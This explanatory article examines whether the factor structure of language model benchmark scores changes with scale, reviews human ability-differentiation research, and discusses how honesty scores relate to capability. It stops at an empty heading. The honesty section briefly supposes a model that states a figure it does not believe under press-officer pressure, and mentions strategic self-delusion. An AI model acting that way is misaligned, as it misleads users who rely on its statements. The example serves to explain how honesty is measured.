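# Whether the factor structure of language model abilities changes with scale, and how honesty relates to general capability

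## The two questions and the statistics they need

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, programming, law, medicine and many other subjects, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people in 1904, when he found that those who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on very different ones. He proposed a single hidden variable, g or general intelligence, to explain it. His idea grew into factor analysis, a family of methods that explain the correlations among many tests by a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. Since 2023, researchers have applied these methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

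Scores on different tests correlate more strongly in language models than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a mean correlation between tests of 0.73. The mean in human samples is roughly 0.45 to 0.50.

The first question is whether the factor structure stays the same as models grow, or whether abilities become less correlated or regroup. Growth can mean a higher parameter count (the number of adjustable weights in a model) or more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). In research on people, the hypothesis that abilities correlate less strongly in abler people is called ability differentiation. For language models, Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor was strongest around 2023 and has weakened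 since, though his latest period contains only four models.

The other question is whether scores for honesty and other safety properties rise with the general factor, fall as it rises, or vary independently of it. Developers report these scores as evidence that a model is trustworthy, but a score that rises only because newer models know more facts is poor evidence of that.

### The score table and its correlations

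Studying either question starts with a table whose rows are models and whose columns are benchmarks. The set of benchmarks is called the battery, and the set of models is called the model population. For example, *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) uses 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Only 96 of the configurations have a score on every benchmark.

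Most columns hold a percentage of correct answers, but GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, reports a rating from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To put the columns on a common scale, the analyst first standardizes each one, subtracting its mean from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, z_ij, is the standardized score of model i on benchmark j. The correlation between benchmarks j and k is the sum of z_ij × z_ik over all N models, divided by N − 1. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the models that beat the average on one benchmark tend to beat it on the other. The correlation matrix, R, lists these values for every pair of benchmarks, with ones on the diagonal.

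A battery of tests shows a positive manifold if every pair of tests is positively correlated. In Ilić and Gignac's data, all 66 correlations are positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. Only the sign matters for this condition, so the correlation of 0.04 that Krakauer reports between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, also meets it. Measurement error lowers correlations, and short tests have more of it. Among Ilić and Gignac's six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the mean correlation was 0.63.

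### Components and factors

Two matrices with 66 separate entries each are hard to compare by eye, so principal component analysis is used to condense them. The method finds the weighted sum of the standardized scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to one. That sum is the first principal component, its variance is the first eigenvalue of R, and its weights form the matching eigenvector. An eigenvector v satisfies Rv = cv, where c is the eigenvalue. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. With p tests, the eigenvalues add up to p, so the first eigenvalue divided by p is the fraction of total score variance that the first component captures, called the first-component share.

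If four tests all correlate 0.8 with one another, the first component weights them equally by symmetry. Each row of the correlation matrix R holds one 1 and three entries of 0.8, so multiplying R by a vector of equal weights scales that vector by 1 + 3(0.8) = 3.4, which is the first eigenvalue. The other three eigenvalues are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 each, and the first-component share is 3.4/4 = 85%. If the correlations drop to 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 2.5 and the share is 62.5%. Four uncorrelated tests would still give a share of 25%.

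For p tests with a common correlation r, the share is r + (1 − r)/p, so it depends on the number of tests. At a correlation of 0.5, four tests give 62.5% and twelve give 54.2%. Comparing shares across studies therefore requires checking how many benchmarks each study used.

Principal components are summaries of the scores. The common factor model is a hypothesis about where the scores come from:

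x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one model's standardized scores, f is its position on one or more factors, Λ is the table of loadings, and e is the part of each score the factors do not account for. The e terms are uncorrelated with f and with each other, so the factors must account for every correlation between tests. With a single factor, a test's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A factor that accounts for most of what the tests share is called the general factor, or g. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses this notation to describe two extreme cases. In the first, every benchmark has its own factor and the factors are uncorrelated, which is the naive way to read a leaderboard. In the second, a single g accounts for everything the questions across all benchmarks have in common.

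The two methods differ in how they treat the e terms. A test's unique variance combines variance specific to that test with random error, and standard factor analysis estimates only their sum, as *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model* confirms. In a language model benchmark, the specific part might come from the wording of the instructions or the answer format. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis, read as a factor model, sets e to zero. The components then absorb these test-specific effects along with any shared ability.

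If every pair of the four tests has a correlation of 0.8, each test's loading on the factor is √0.8, about 0.89. The factor then explains 80% of the variance, and the first component explains 85%. At a correlation of 0.5, the factor explains 50% and the component 62.5%. The component's share therefore understates the decline, because it falls by 22.5 percentage points while the factor's share falls by 30.

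Published percentages mix these quantities. Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, which is the average squared loading in their model. The first-component share of the same matrix must be roughly 75% or more, because a mean correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests guarantees a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 11(0.73), or about 9, which is divided by 12 to get the share. Krakauer compares their 66% with his own 90%, but his figure is a first-component share on five benchmarks. Zhu reports a first-component share of 79.4% and also a figure of 74.5%, which is the first factor's part of the variance that three factors jointly explain. In a one-factor model, that second figure would be 100% by definition.

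The word "loading" also has to be read with care, because Krakauer uses it for the entries of the eigenvector. These are about 0.45 for each of his five benchmarks, so they look low. His first eigenvalue is 4.5, and multiplying the entries by its square root gives correlations of about 0.95.

How many factors to keep is a separate decision. If the tests were unrelated and the sample infinite, every eigenvalue would be 1, but in a finite sample some exceed 1 by chance. An older rule that keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 therefore tends to keep too many. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, bases its threshold on random data instead. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes the steps. Researchers generate many tables of random numbers (100 in that study), each the same size as the real one, and compute their eigenvalues. They then compare the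 largest real eigenvalue with the largest from each random table, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. They keep a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the mean or, more strictly, the 95th percentile of the matching random eigenvalues.

On Zhu's 96 complete rows, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule keeps one factor. The rule can give the wrong number of factors. It also indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model fitted those data badly, and they chose a model with a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

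### Three kinds of structural change

A general factor can weaken, the number of factors can rise, or tests can move from one factor to another while the number stays the same. These changes are easy to confuse, and four invented tests, A to D, show why no single statistic can distinguish them.

| Structure | Correlations | Eigenvalues | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong general factor | all 0.8 | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 85% |
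| Weaker general factor | all 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Two factors | A–B and C–D 0.9, others 0.3 | 2.5, 1.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 62.5% |
| Two factors, regrouped | A–C and B–D 0.9, others 0.3 | 2.5, 1.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 62.5% |

Suppose the share falls from 85% to 62.5%. All the correlations may have dropped to 0.5, in which case one factor still suffices, or the tests may have split into two pairs. The mean correlation is 0.5 in both cases, and only the second eigenvalue distinguishes them. It would be 1.3 if the tests had split, which is above the random-data threshold for a sample of a few hundred models, and 0.5 if they had not, which is below it. If the pairing then changes, so that A goes with C instead of B, the eigenvalues stay the same, and an analyst would have to look at the loadings to notice the change.

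Real test batteries can also have a strong first factor and still contain others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, while parallel analysis of the same data retains up to three factors. A study of how factor structure changes should therefore report the first factor's share of the variance, the number of factors and the loadings. It should also compare groups of models with a similar spread of ability, because correlations shrink when the models in a group have nearly the same ability (range restriction).

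These statistics describe a population of models, not the inside of any one model. A single model has a score on each benchmark, but a correlation between abilities exists only across many models. A general factor describes how models differ, and it need not correspond to any general-purpose reasoning machinery within them. Krakauer likewise distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity.

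The statistical version can arise without the causal one, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. If each test draws on a random half of thousands of small, independent skills, any two tests share about half of their skills and correlate about 0.5. Four such tests have a first-component share of 62.5%, even though no general ability produced the scores.

A dominant factor among language models could have further explanations. Developers train the models on overlapping text from the internet, and later models improve on earlier ones in all areas. Models also differ greatly in size, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is in effect a proxy for size.

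### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

The question about safety scores requires distinguishing accuracy, honesty and truthfulness, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate what a model believes from what it states. Accuracy is the match between belief and fact, and honesty is the match between statement and belief. Truthfulness is the match between statement and fact, so it depends on both accuracy and honesty. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They leave open whether this is belief in the human sense.

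One of their sample facts is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model always answers that the rate was above 5% when asked neutrally, but writes that it was below 5% when a prompt casts it as a press officer with a record to defend. The model is accurate, because its belief is right, but its statement to the contrary is untruthful and dishonest. A second model that believes the rate was below 5% and says so is just as untruthful, but honest. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call the second model's kind of error a capability failure. They note that the usual truthfulness tests cannot distinguish it from lying, because they only check statements against facts.

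Papers use "truthful" and "honest" differently, so a reader has to check what a given score measures. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) quotes 2021 definitions by Owain Evans and colleagues that agree with the ones above: a truthful AI states only what is true, and an honest AI states only what it believes. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), instead use "truthful" for sincerely asserting only what Claude believes, which Evans calls honesty. Definitions also differ on whether matching statement to belief is enough for honesty. If it is, a system that gains from saying something false would have an incentive to come to believe it, and would then count as honest. *Honesty and Its Limits* proposes a stricter definition that counts such strategic delusion as dishonesty.

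Ren and colleagues class honesty as a propensity, something a model tends to do, rather than a capability, something it can do. The relevant statistic is then the correlation across models between honesty scores and capability scores. A model's capability score is its position on the general factor or first component of a set of capability benchmarks.

Suppose a model believes the right answer to a proportion a of yes-or-no questions and, independently, states what it believes on a proportion h. Its statement is true when it reports a right belief or contradicts a wrong one, so its truthfulness rate is ah + (1 − a)(1 − h). With honesty fixed at h = 0.9, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts truthfulness from 58% to 82%. In a population of equally honest models, a truthfulness benchmark would therefore load on the general factor simply because accuracy does. If h is below one half, as it might be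 under heavy pressure to lie, models that know more make fewer true statements.

When a reaches 1, truthfulness equals h. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one most probable under the agent's own model of the world, and show that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. In practice, a truthfulness benchmark therefore measures honesty if every model in the population can answer its questions, and largely measures knowledge if the questions are hard.

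## What research on human ability differentiation found

### Spearman's claim and its revival

Spearman proposed ability differentiation in his 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*. He compared 78 ordinary schoolchildren with 22 children he labelled "defective". *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) reports that the mean correlation among 12 tests was 0.466 in the ordinary group and 0.782 in the other. These averages imply that the first principal component explained at least 51% of the variance in the ordinary group and at least 80% in the other.

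Spearman explained the difference by comparing general ability to the coal in a steam engine. Doubling the coal does not double the engine's speed, and he thought an extra unit of general ability likewise helped an able person less than a weak one. He borrowed the phrase "law of diminishing returns" from economics and used it tentatively. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, note that he did not include it among the 31 laws he listed in one of his books.

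Psychologists largely forgot the idea until 1989, when Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel rediscovered it. They took the people the publisher had tested to set scoring standards for the Wechsler intelligence scales and divided them into five ability groups. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest group (IQ below 78) to about 0.4 in the highest (IQ above 122).

On both scales, almost two-thirds of the decline came between the lowest ability group and the next, and there was no decline between the top two. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the “Law of Diminishing Returns”*, quote the average correlations before any correction for measurement error. From the lowest group to the highest, these were 0.56, 0.37, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.26 on the adult scale and 0.42, 0.29, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.22 on the children's scale. The figures are more consistent with very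 low ability strengthening the correlations between test scores than with every gain in ability weakening them.

### How large the difference is

Researchers usually divide people into low and high scorers on one test, then compare how much of the variance in the remaining tests the first component captures in each half. In 1996 Ian Deary and colleagues did this with 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who had taken eight aptitude tests. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) reports that when the children were split on verbal reasoning, the first component captured 43.6% of the variance in the other seven tests among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. If all seven tests correlated equally with one another, those shares would correspond to correlations of 0.34 and 0.26.

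Tucker-Drob puts the gap in the same study at only about 2 points between low and high groups that Deary's team formed to have similar score distributions. The larger figures may partly reflect the use of a simple split, which can leave one half with a wider spread of ability than the other.

Arden and Plomin gave British twins two verbal and two nonverbal tests at each of ages 7, 9 and 10. They had usable data from 9,632 children at age 7 and 1,645 at age 10. They put one twin from each pair into sample A and the other into sample B, split each sample by score on the test with the highest loading, and analysed the other three tests.

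| Children and splitting test | Share, low scorers | Share, high scorers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish, verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% | 7.4 |
| Irish, space relations | 52.9% | 46.2% | 6.7 |
| Irish, numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% | 5.3 |
| Twins at 7, vocabulary, sample A | 45.9% | 42.3% | 3.6 |
| Twins at 7, vocabulary, sample B | 45.7% | 41.0% | 4.7 |
| Twins at 9, puzzles, sample A | 53.3% | 50.2% | 3.1 |
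| Twins at 9, puzzles, sample B | 52.4% | 52.0% | 0.4 |
| Twins at 10, vocabulary, sample A | 54.5% | 50.6% | 3.9 |
| Twins at 10, vocabulary, sample B | 53.2% | 51.0% | 2.2 |

Only the gaps at age 7 were statistically significant, and they came mainly from the girls. All six gaps among the twins were in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than six separate studies would be, because the samples contain siblings and many of the same children were tested again at later ages.

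Other test batteries have given very different gaps. Tucker-Drob's review includes gaps of about 2 points among 3,430 university applicants, about 12 points in the Spanish norming sample of the Wechsler adult scale, and 23 points (52% against 29%) among 6,359 people aged 2 to 95. It also includes a careful study of twins aged 49 to 92, in which neither the number of factors nor their loadings differed between ability groups.

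Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies from 106 articles spanning a century. Correlations and loadings on g were lower in more able groups, and this effect stayed nearly constant over that period. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence*, a 2022 review, included only 51 methodologically sound studies, with 264,300 participants. Its results mostly supported ability differentiation in both children and adults.

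The clearest estimate of the effect's size comes from *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a meta-analysis of the original scores of 42,207 German children and adolescents in 29 norming samples. The analysis modeled each test's loading as changing smoothly with ability, rather than splitting the samples. The coefficient for that change was −0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028). If the coefficient multiplies the square of g, as in Tucker-Drob's version of the model, the loading falls by twice that amount, about 0.09, for each standard deviation of ability. A test with a loading of 0.70 for average children would then have a loading of about 0.61 for children one standard deviation above the average and 0.79 for those one below. This change is much smaller than the contrast in Spearman's data.

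However, an analysis of large Wechsler norming samples from the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands found no effect of ability or age. Using the German versions of the Wechsler tests, Moritz Breit and colleagues later reported ability differentiation at every age in a sample of 4,129 people, with the largest effects in young adults (*The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, 2025). Even within one family of tests, then, different countries and editions can give opposite results. On balance, the evidence favours a real but modest effect in people, and a single null result or a single large gap is weak evidence about it.

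### Differentiation by age

Henry Garrett proposed a separate hypothesis about age, arguing in 1938 and 1946 that a child starts with one general ability that gradually breaks up into distinct aptitudes. Benjamin Balinsky added in 1941 that the aptitudes merge again later in adult life, which psychologists call dedifferentiation. The age and ability hypotheses are hard to separate because children become abler as they grow. Lienert and Crott pointed out in 1964 that ability differentiation alone could produce Garrett's pattern, and Balinsky's as well, since many abilities decline in old age.

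The evidence for age differentiation in childhood is poor. Among Arden and Plomin's twins, the first component's share of the variance in all four tests rose from 48.5% at age 7 to 53.4% at 9 and 54.3% at 10. Garrett predicted the opposite, though the children took different tests each time, by telephone at 7, in posted booklets at 9 and online at 10. Blum and Holling also found that correlations increase with age. The German meta-analysis put the age effect at 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. *Variations in cognitive abilities across the life course*, which draws on more than 40,000 people in the United Kingdom, found that the general factor kept about the same strength across most of the adult age range.

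In *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*, Petrova (2026) reports that Breit's team found the general factor weakened from early childhood to the first school years, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, then weakened again from the thirties to about sixty. A study that compared only two ages could find a rise, a fall or no change, depending on the ages.

Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, suggest that earlier studies looked for age differentiation in the wrong place. They used data on 17,979 American children, whom government researchers assessed up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Their model let each score load on both a general factor and a factor specific to the ability tested, so the specific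 part could grow without any fall in the general part.

In mathematics, the general loading fell only slightly, from 0.88 at the start of kindergarten to 0.84 in fourth grade, while the specific loading rose from about zero to 0.41. Squaring the loadings gives each factor's share of the variance in mathematics scores, which fell from 77% to 70% for the general factor and rose from about zero to 17% for the specific factor. Reading changed similarly. Working memory fit this pattern less well because its general loading fell from 0.72 to 0.59 as its specific loading rose, but the general loadings showed no consistent trend across the five subjects.

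The same data also showed ability differentiation. Of 34 coefficients for the change in loading with ability, 26 were negative, as the hypothesis predicts, six were not significant and two were positive. Bardach and colleagues conclude that ability affects the general factor and age affects the specific ones. But because each academic subject had only one test, they could not distinguish a growing mathematical ability from a growing effect of that particular mathematics test.

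### When the tests are too easy

Fogarty and Stankov argued that the law of diminishing returns reflects the difficulty of the tests more than the people who take them. Most intelligence tests target the middle of the population, so very able people find them easy and score close together near the top. Small slips then determine their ranking on each test, which lowers the correlations between tests. On tests that only able people can manage, less able people should score close together near the bottom, and the correlations should be lower among them instead.

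Fogarty and Stankov tested boys of about 15 at an Australian school, 25 with high aptitude scores and 20 with low ones. To make the tests hard, they asked the boys to do two tasks at once, such as finding figures hidden in a drawing while listening for a changed note in a tune. They combined the results into one score for perception and one for reasoning, and analysed these together with the boys' aptitude scores. The first component captured 67% of the variance in the high group and 37% in the low group. It would capture 33% if the three measures were unrelated, so the low group's scores had almost nothing in common.

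The groups were very small, and the statistical support is weak. A test of the full correlation matrices found no significant difference between the groups. Fogarty and Stankov report that the correlation between perception and reasoning did differ significantly (0.44 and −0.02, z = 1.70). However, the standard formula gives a z-value of about 1.5 for groups of this size, which is below the one-sided threshold of 1.645.

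Their second study used speed tests, which have questions easy enough for everyone, so people differ in how fast they answer. They compared the 28 people with the highest general scores and the 29 with the lowest, out of 179 participants who were mostly students. The first eigenvalue for four speed tests was practically the same in both groups, at 2.42 in the high group and 2.34 in the low group. However, none of the low scorers in that study had an IQ below about 92, and probably none in the first study had one below 80. Both studies therefore did not cover the range where Detterman and Daniel found most of their decline.

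Tucker-Drob agreed that difficulty matters, and showed in simulations that adding easy or hard questions to a test can create the appearance of differentiation, or of its opposite, in total scores. In his own study of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101, he therefore used scores that account for question difficulty and checked that they did not cluster at the top or bottom of the scale. Ability differentiation still appeared, even when he kept only people within one standard deviation of the average, so test difficulty does not explain all the human evidence.

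### Proposed causes

One explanation is that general ability is a shared resource that stops limiting performance once a person has enough of it. Suppose a person's score on each task is the lower of two numbers, a central capacity used by every task and a skill specific to that task. Someone with skills of 5, 7 and 9 and a central capacity of 3 scores 3 on all three tasks. With a capacity of 8, the same person scores 5, 7 and 8. Scores on different tasks therefore rise and fall together among people with little capacity, but mostly reflect the separate skills among people with plenty. Mike Anderson's theory of the minimal cognitive architecture works like this, and *Binet's Error* identifies its shared limit as the speed of basic processing. Detterman and Daniel reasoned similarly that a deficient central process limits everything else to the same level.

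Other theories explain differentiation without a central resource. Each test uses many mental processes, some of which are shared with other tests. If low scorers mostly struggle with the shared processes and high scorers mostly with those specific to one test, correlations will be higher among the low scorers. Bardach and colleagues mention theories of this type, in which g reflects different combinations of processes in different people. These theories resemble Thomson's 1916 argument from overlapping skills. Since both kinds of theory predict the same correlations, finding differentiation does not show that g is a real capacity.

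In a third account, Raymond Cattell proposed that people invest a general reasoning ability in particular fields, according to their interests and surroundings. A child who likes mathematics practises it, and mathematical skill gradually separates from the rest. Cattell's theory mainly concerns age, and the growing subject-specific loadings in Bardach's data fit it well. The rival theory of mutualism holds that abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop, so correlations should rise during childhood, as they did among the British twins. Some researchers have also attributed ability differentiation to unequal schooling. Arden and Plomin doubt this, because their twins followed the same national curriculum and still showed the small gap.

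The pattern may also have a purely statistical origin. Sorjonen and colleagues studied how a person's average score relates to how much their scores vary. If a test has a ceiling, for example, scores near the top have little room to vary. The researchers examined two signs that have been used as evidence for Spearman's law: the general factor has a longer tail at the low end, and abler people's scores scatter more widely around the values the factor predicts. Besides intelligence tests, they analysed reaction times, Olympic decathlon results and 15 years of income data, where a law about mental ability should have no special role.

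In all four datasets, the likelihood of each sign varied with the relation between average and variation. When higher averages went with less variation, the first sign became more likely and the second less likely. Only about 1% of the 2,469 subsamples showed both signs. Sorjonen and colleagues raise the possibility that the law is generally an artifact. However, they did not test the comparison of first-component shares that most of the older evidence uses, and the models that let loadings vary with ability mostly failed to converge on their data.

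Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated the effect of disturbances such as illness, low motivation or a poor grasp of the language, which can lower all of a person's scores at once. Affected people tend to end up in the low-scoring group, and because some are affected more than others, their scores on different tests rise and fall together. Correlations between tests are then higher in the low group, even if the underlying abilities have the same structure at every level.

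### Applying this to language models

Fogarty and Stankov's objection also applies to language models. If every leading model gets nearly all of a benchmark's questions right, the benchmark can no longer rank them, and its correlations with other benchmarks will fall. The general factor may therefore seem to weaken among the strongest models only because the benchmarks have become too easy. Sorjonen and Melin's disturbance has a counterpart too. A model that fails to follow the required answer format loses points on many benchmarks at once. Weak models probably do this more often, which would raise the correlations between benchmarks in that group.

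Bardach and colleagues cite a power analysis that found at least 1,450 people are needed to detect ability differentiation with a statistical model like theirs. Zhu's 96 complete rows and the four language models in Krakauer's latest period fall far short of that. Samples this small could reveal a change much larger than the one in people, but a null result would be weak evidence that there was no change.

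The distinction between ability and age roughly parallels the one between a model's capability and its release date, because newer models are usually more capable. But a newer model is often a different system with different training data, so comparing model generations is more like comparing children born in different decades than following one group as it grows up.

The biggest difference between human and language model studies is how test-takers enter the sample. Test publishers recruit people to match a census, so "high ability" has a fixed meaning relative to a known population. Language models have no census to match, so a leaderboard contains whichever models companies and hobbyists built and someone chose to test, and a model that counts as strong one year may be below average the next. Many entries are also modified copies of one another. Arden and Plomin put twins in separate samples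 because twins share half or all of their genes, and two models fine-tuned from the same base may have even more in common. A table of 500 models can therefore contain far fewer than 500 independent cases.

Developers also select which models to release, partly by their benchmark scores. Arden and Plomin avoided splitting their twins on the overall score because doing so creates artificial negative correlations between tests. A child whose overall score passes the cutoff despite a poor result on one test must have done well on the others. If developers hold back models with disappointing overall results, the same effect could lower the correlations between benchmarks among the models they release.

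The causes proposed for humans apply only partly to language models. A small parameter count might limit a model on every task, much as slow processing might limit a person. But models specialize because developers decide what to train them for. If one company concentrates on programming and another on conversation, their models' abilities will correlate less, even if greater capability does not itself change the factor structure.

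## Assembling the scores and estimating the general factor

Published factor analyses of language models have kept anywhere from one factor to eight. Part of the disagreement comes from choices researchers make before they estimate anything, such as which models to include and how to handle missing scores. The rest comes from how they decide the number of factors and whether they want to describe the scores or predict new ones.

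### Which models count as separate test-takers

Public leaderboards give modified copies of models their own rows. Developers make these copies by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset), merging two models (combining their weights), or quantizing one (storing its weights with less precision). The extra rows overstate the number of independent cases and, as *AI Cartography* warns, bias the factor structure towards the largest model families.

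Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models listed in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They used a clustering algorithm to remove near-copies, which left 2,680, then dropped 264 that had since disappeared from the site and one that appeared twice. Among the remaining 2,415, they treated two models as duplicates if they had the same parameter count and 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other, which left 591. The name rule is crude, because any two names of up to 20 characters meet it, however different the models are. But the results were very similar to those for all 2,415 models and for a sample of 1,599 that the researchers selected by judgement.

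Commercial models raise a different problem because many can run at several reasoning settings, which control how much intermediate text the model generates before it answers. Zhu gives each setting its own row. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges a model's settings in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. When Zhu reduced the data to one row per base model, the number of complete rows fell only from 96 to 89, but the first factor's share of the variance explained by three factors together rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Because removing seven rows changed this share by almost 16 points, small differences in it between studies mean little.

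Researchers also have to decide which kinds of model to analyse together, and studies have chosen differently. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 base models from 21 families and examined instruction-tuned models separately. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, combined both kinds in a sample of 29 models, including nine from OpenAI and eight from Cohere. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* left reasoning models out of its main analysis because they cost more to run and have extra settings to choose.

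### Which benchmarks to include

The number of factors depends partly on which benchmarks the battery includes, because a factor can appear only if several benchmarks share something that the others lack. A battery with four vision tests will probably produce a vision factor, but with only one such test, any separate visual ability ends up in that test's unique variance.

Near-identical tests have the opposite effect and strengthen whatever they share. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests were subjects from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, and their three general-knowledge scores correlated 0.98 to 0.99 with one another. The researchers also removed questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which makes each test more consistent and tends to raise its correlations with others. They acknowledge that such a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general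 factor. However, the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales are also fairly similar to one another, and they correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, compared with 0.73 in language models.

A study of how truthfulness relates to capability has to keep truthfulness tests out of the capability battery. Burnell's and Ruan's batteries both include TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Correlating TruthfulQA with a capability score that includes it would partly correlate the test with itself.

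Scores should also come from the same testing procedure, since changing the prompt can change the result. Zhu's scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every benchmark itself in the same way. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran their own tests for *From Benchmarks to Skills* and averaged each score over three prompts.

The estimated strength of the general factor also depends on the scale used for the scores. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, most models in Zhu's data score near zero and a few score much higher, so those few dominate its correlations with other benchmarks. Two remedies are to replace each proportion correct, p, with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, or to use only the models' rank order. In the same snapshot, the first factor's share of the jointly explained variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8% with logits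 and to 94.5% with ranks.

### What to do about missing scores

Few models have a score on every benchmark. The simplest solution is to keep only those that do, but this can discard most of the data. It left Zhu with 96 of 421 configurations, and Krakauer with 19 models on five benchmarks. Three of Zhu's twelve benchmarks account for most of the loss, because the leaderboard had scores for only 112 to 121 models on each. Because testers run new and expensive benchmarks mainly on leading models, dropping models with missing scores also narrows the range of ability, which lowers correlations.

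To limit this problem, Zhu set an inclusion rule before looking at any scores. Each benchmark needed scores from at least 60 models, and each model needed scores on at least eight benchmarks. The rule excluded one benchmark, which had scores from only 26 models. Zhu also set aside an image-understanding benchmark because requiring it would have reduced the number of complete rows from 96 to at most 66.

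The alternative is to estimate the missing scores. Epoch AI fills each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five models whose other scores are most similar. Ruan and colleagues fill gaps using the principal components. Both methods assume that a model's missing score follows the pattern of its known scores, which is close to what factor analysis is used to test. The assumption hardly matters in Ruan's data, where less than 1% of scores were missing, but in a table with many gaps it can make the scores look more orderly than they are.

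A researcher can also compute the correlation between two benchmarks from the models that have scores on both. Epoch AI did this in a separate study of 15 benchmarks, requiring at least five shared models for every pair. The median rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models' scores, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

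With only five shared models, though, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.43 to 0.98. The benchmark pairs also cover different periods. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI notes that long time spans help explain some of the highest correlations, including those for benchmarks on which current models differ.

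The cleanest way to avoid missing data is to run every model on every question. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* did this with 65 models from 26 organisations and 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. The drawback is a smaller sample of models.

### How many models are enough

The uncertainty in a correlation r depends on the number of models, N. To calculate it, the analyst converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3). A correlation of 0.80 gives z = 1.10. With 10 models, the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.84 for z, or from 0.34 to 0.95 for the correlation.

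| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 591 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Ten models are too few to reliably detect even a drop in all the correlations from 0.8 to 0.5. A hundred would be enough if they were independent, but if the hundred rows were ten base models at ten nearly identical settings each, the true uncertainty would be close to that for ten models.

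Factor analysis needs more data than estimating a single correlation does. Burnell and colleagues estimated 351 correlations from 29 models. The mean correlation was 0.56, and with that few models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of that size runs from 0.24 to 0.77. Unusual models also strongly affect the results in small samples. On the factor they labelled reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the next highest model scored 1.0. Much of what distinguishes that factor from the others could therefore reflect how OpenAI trained two closely related models.

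### Rules for keeping factors

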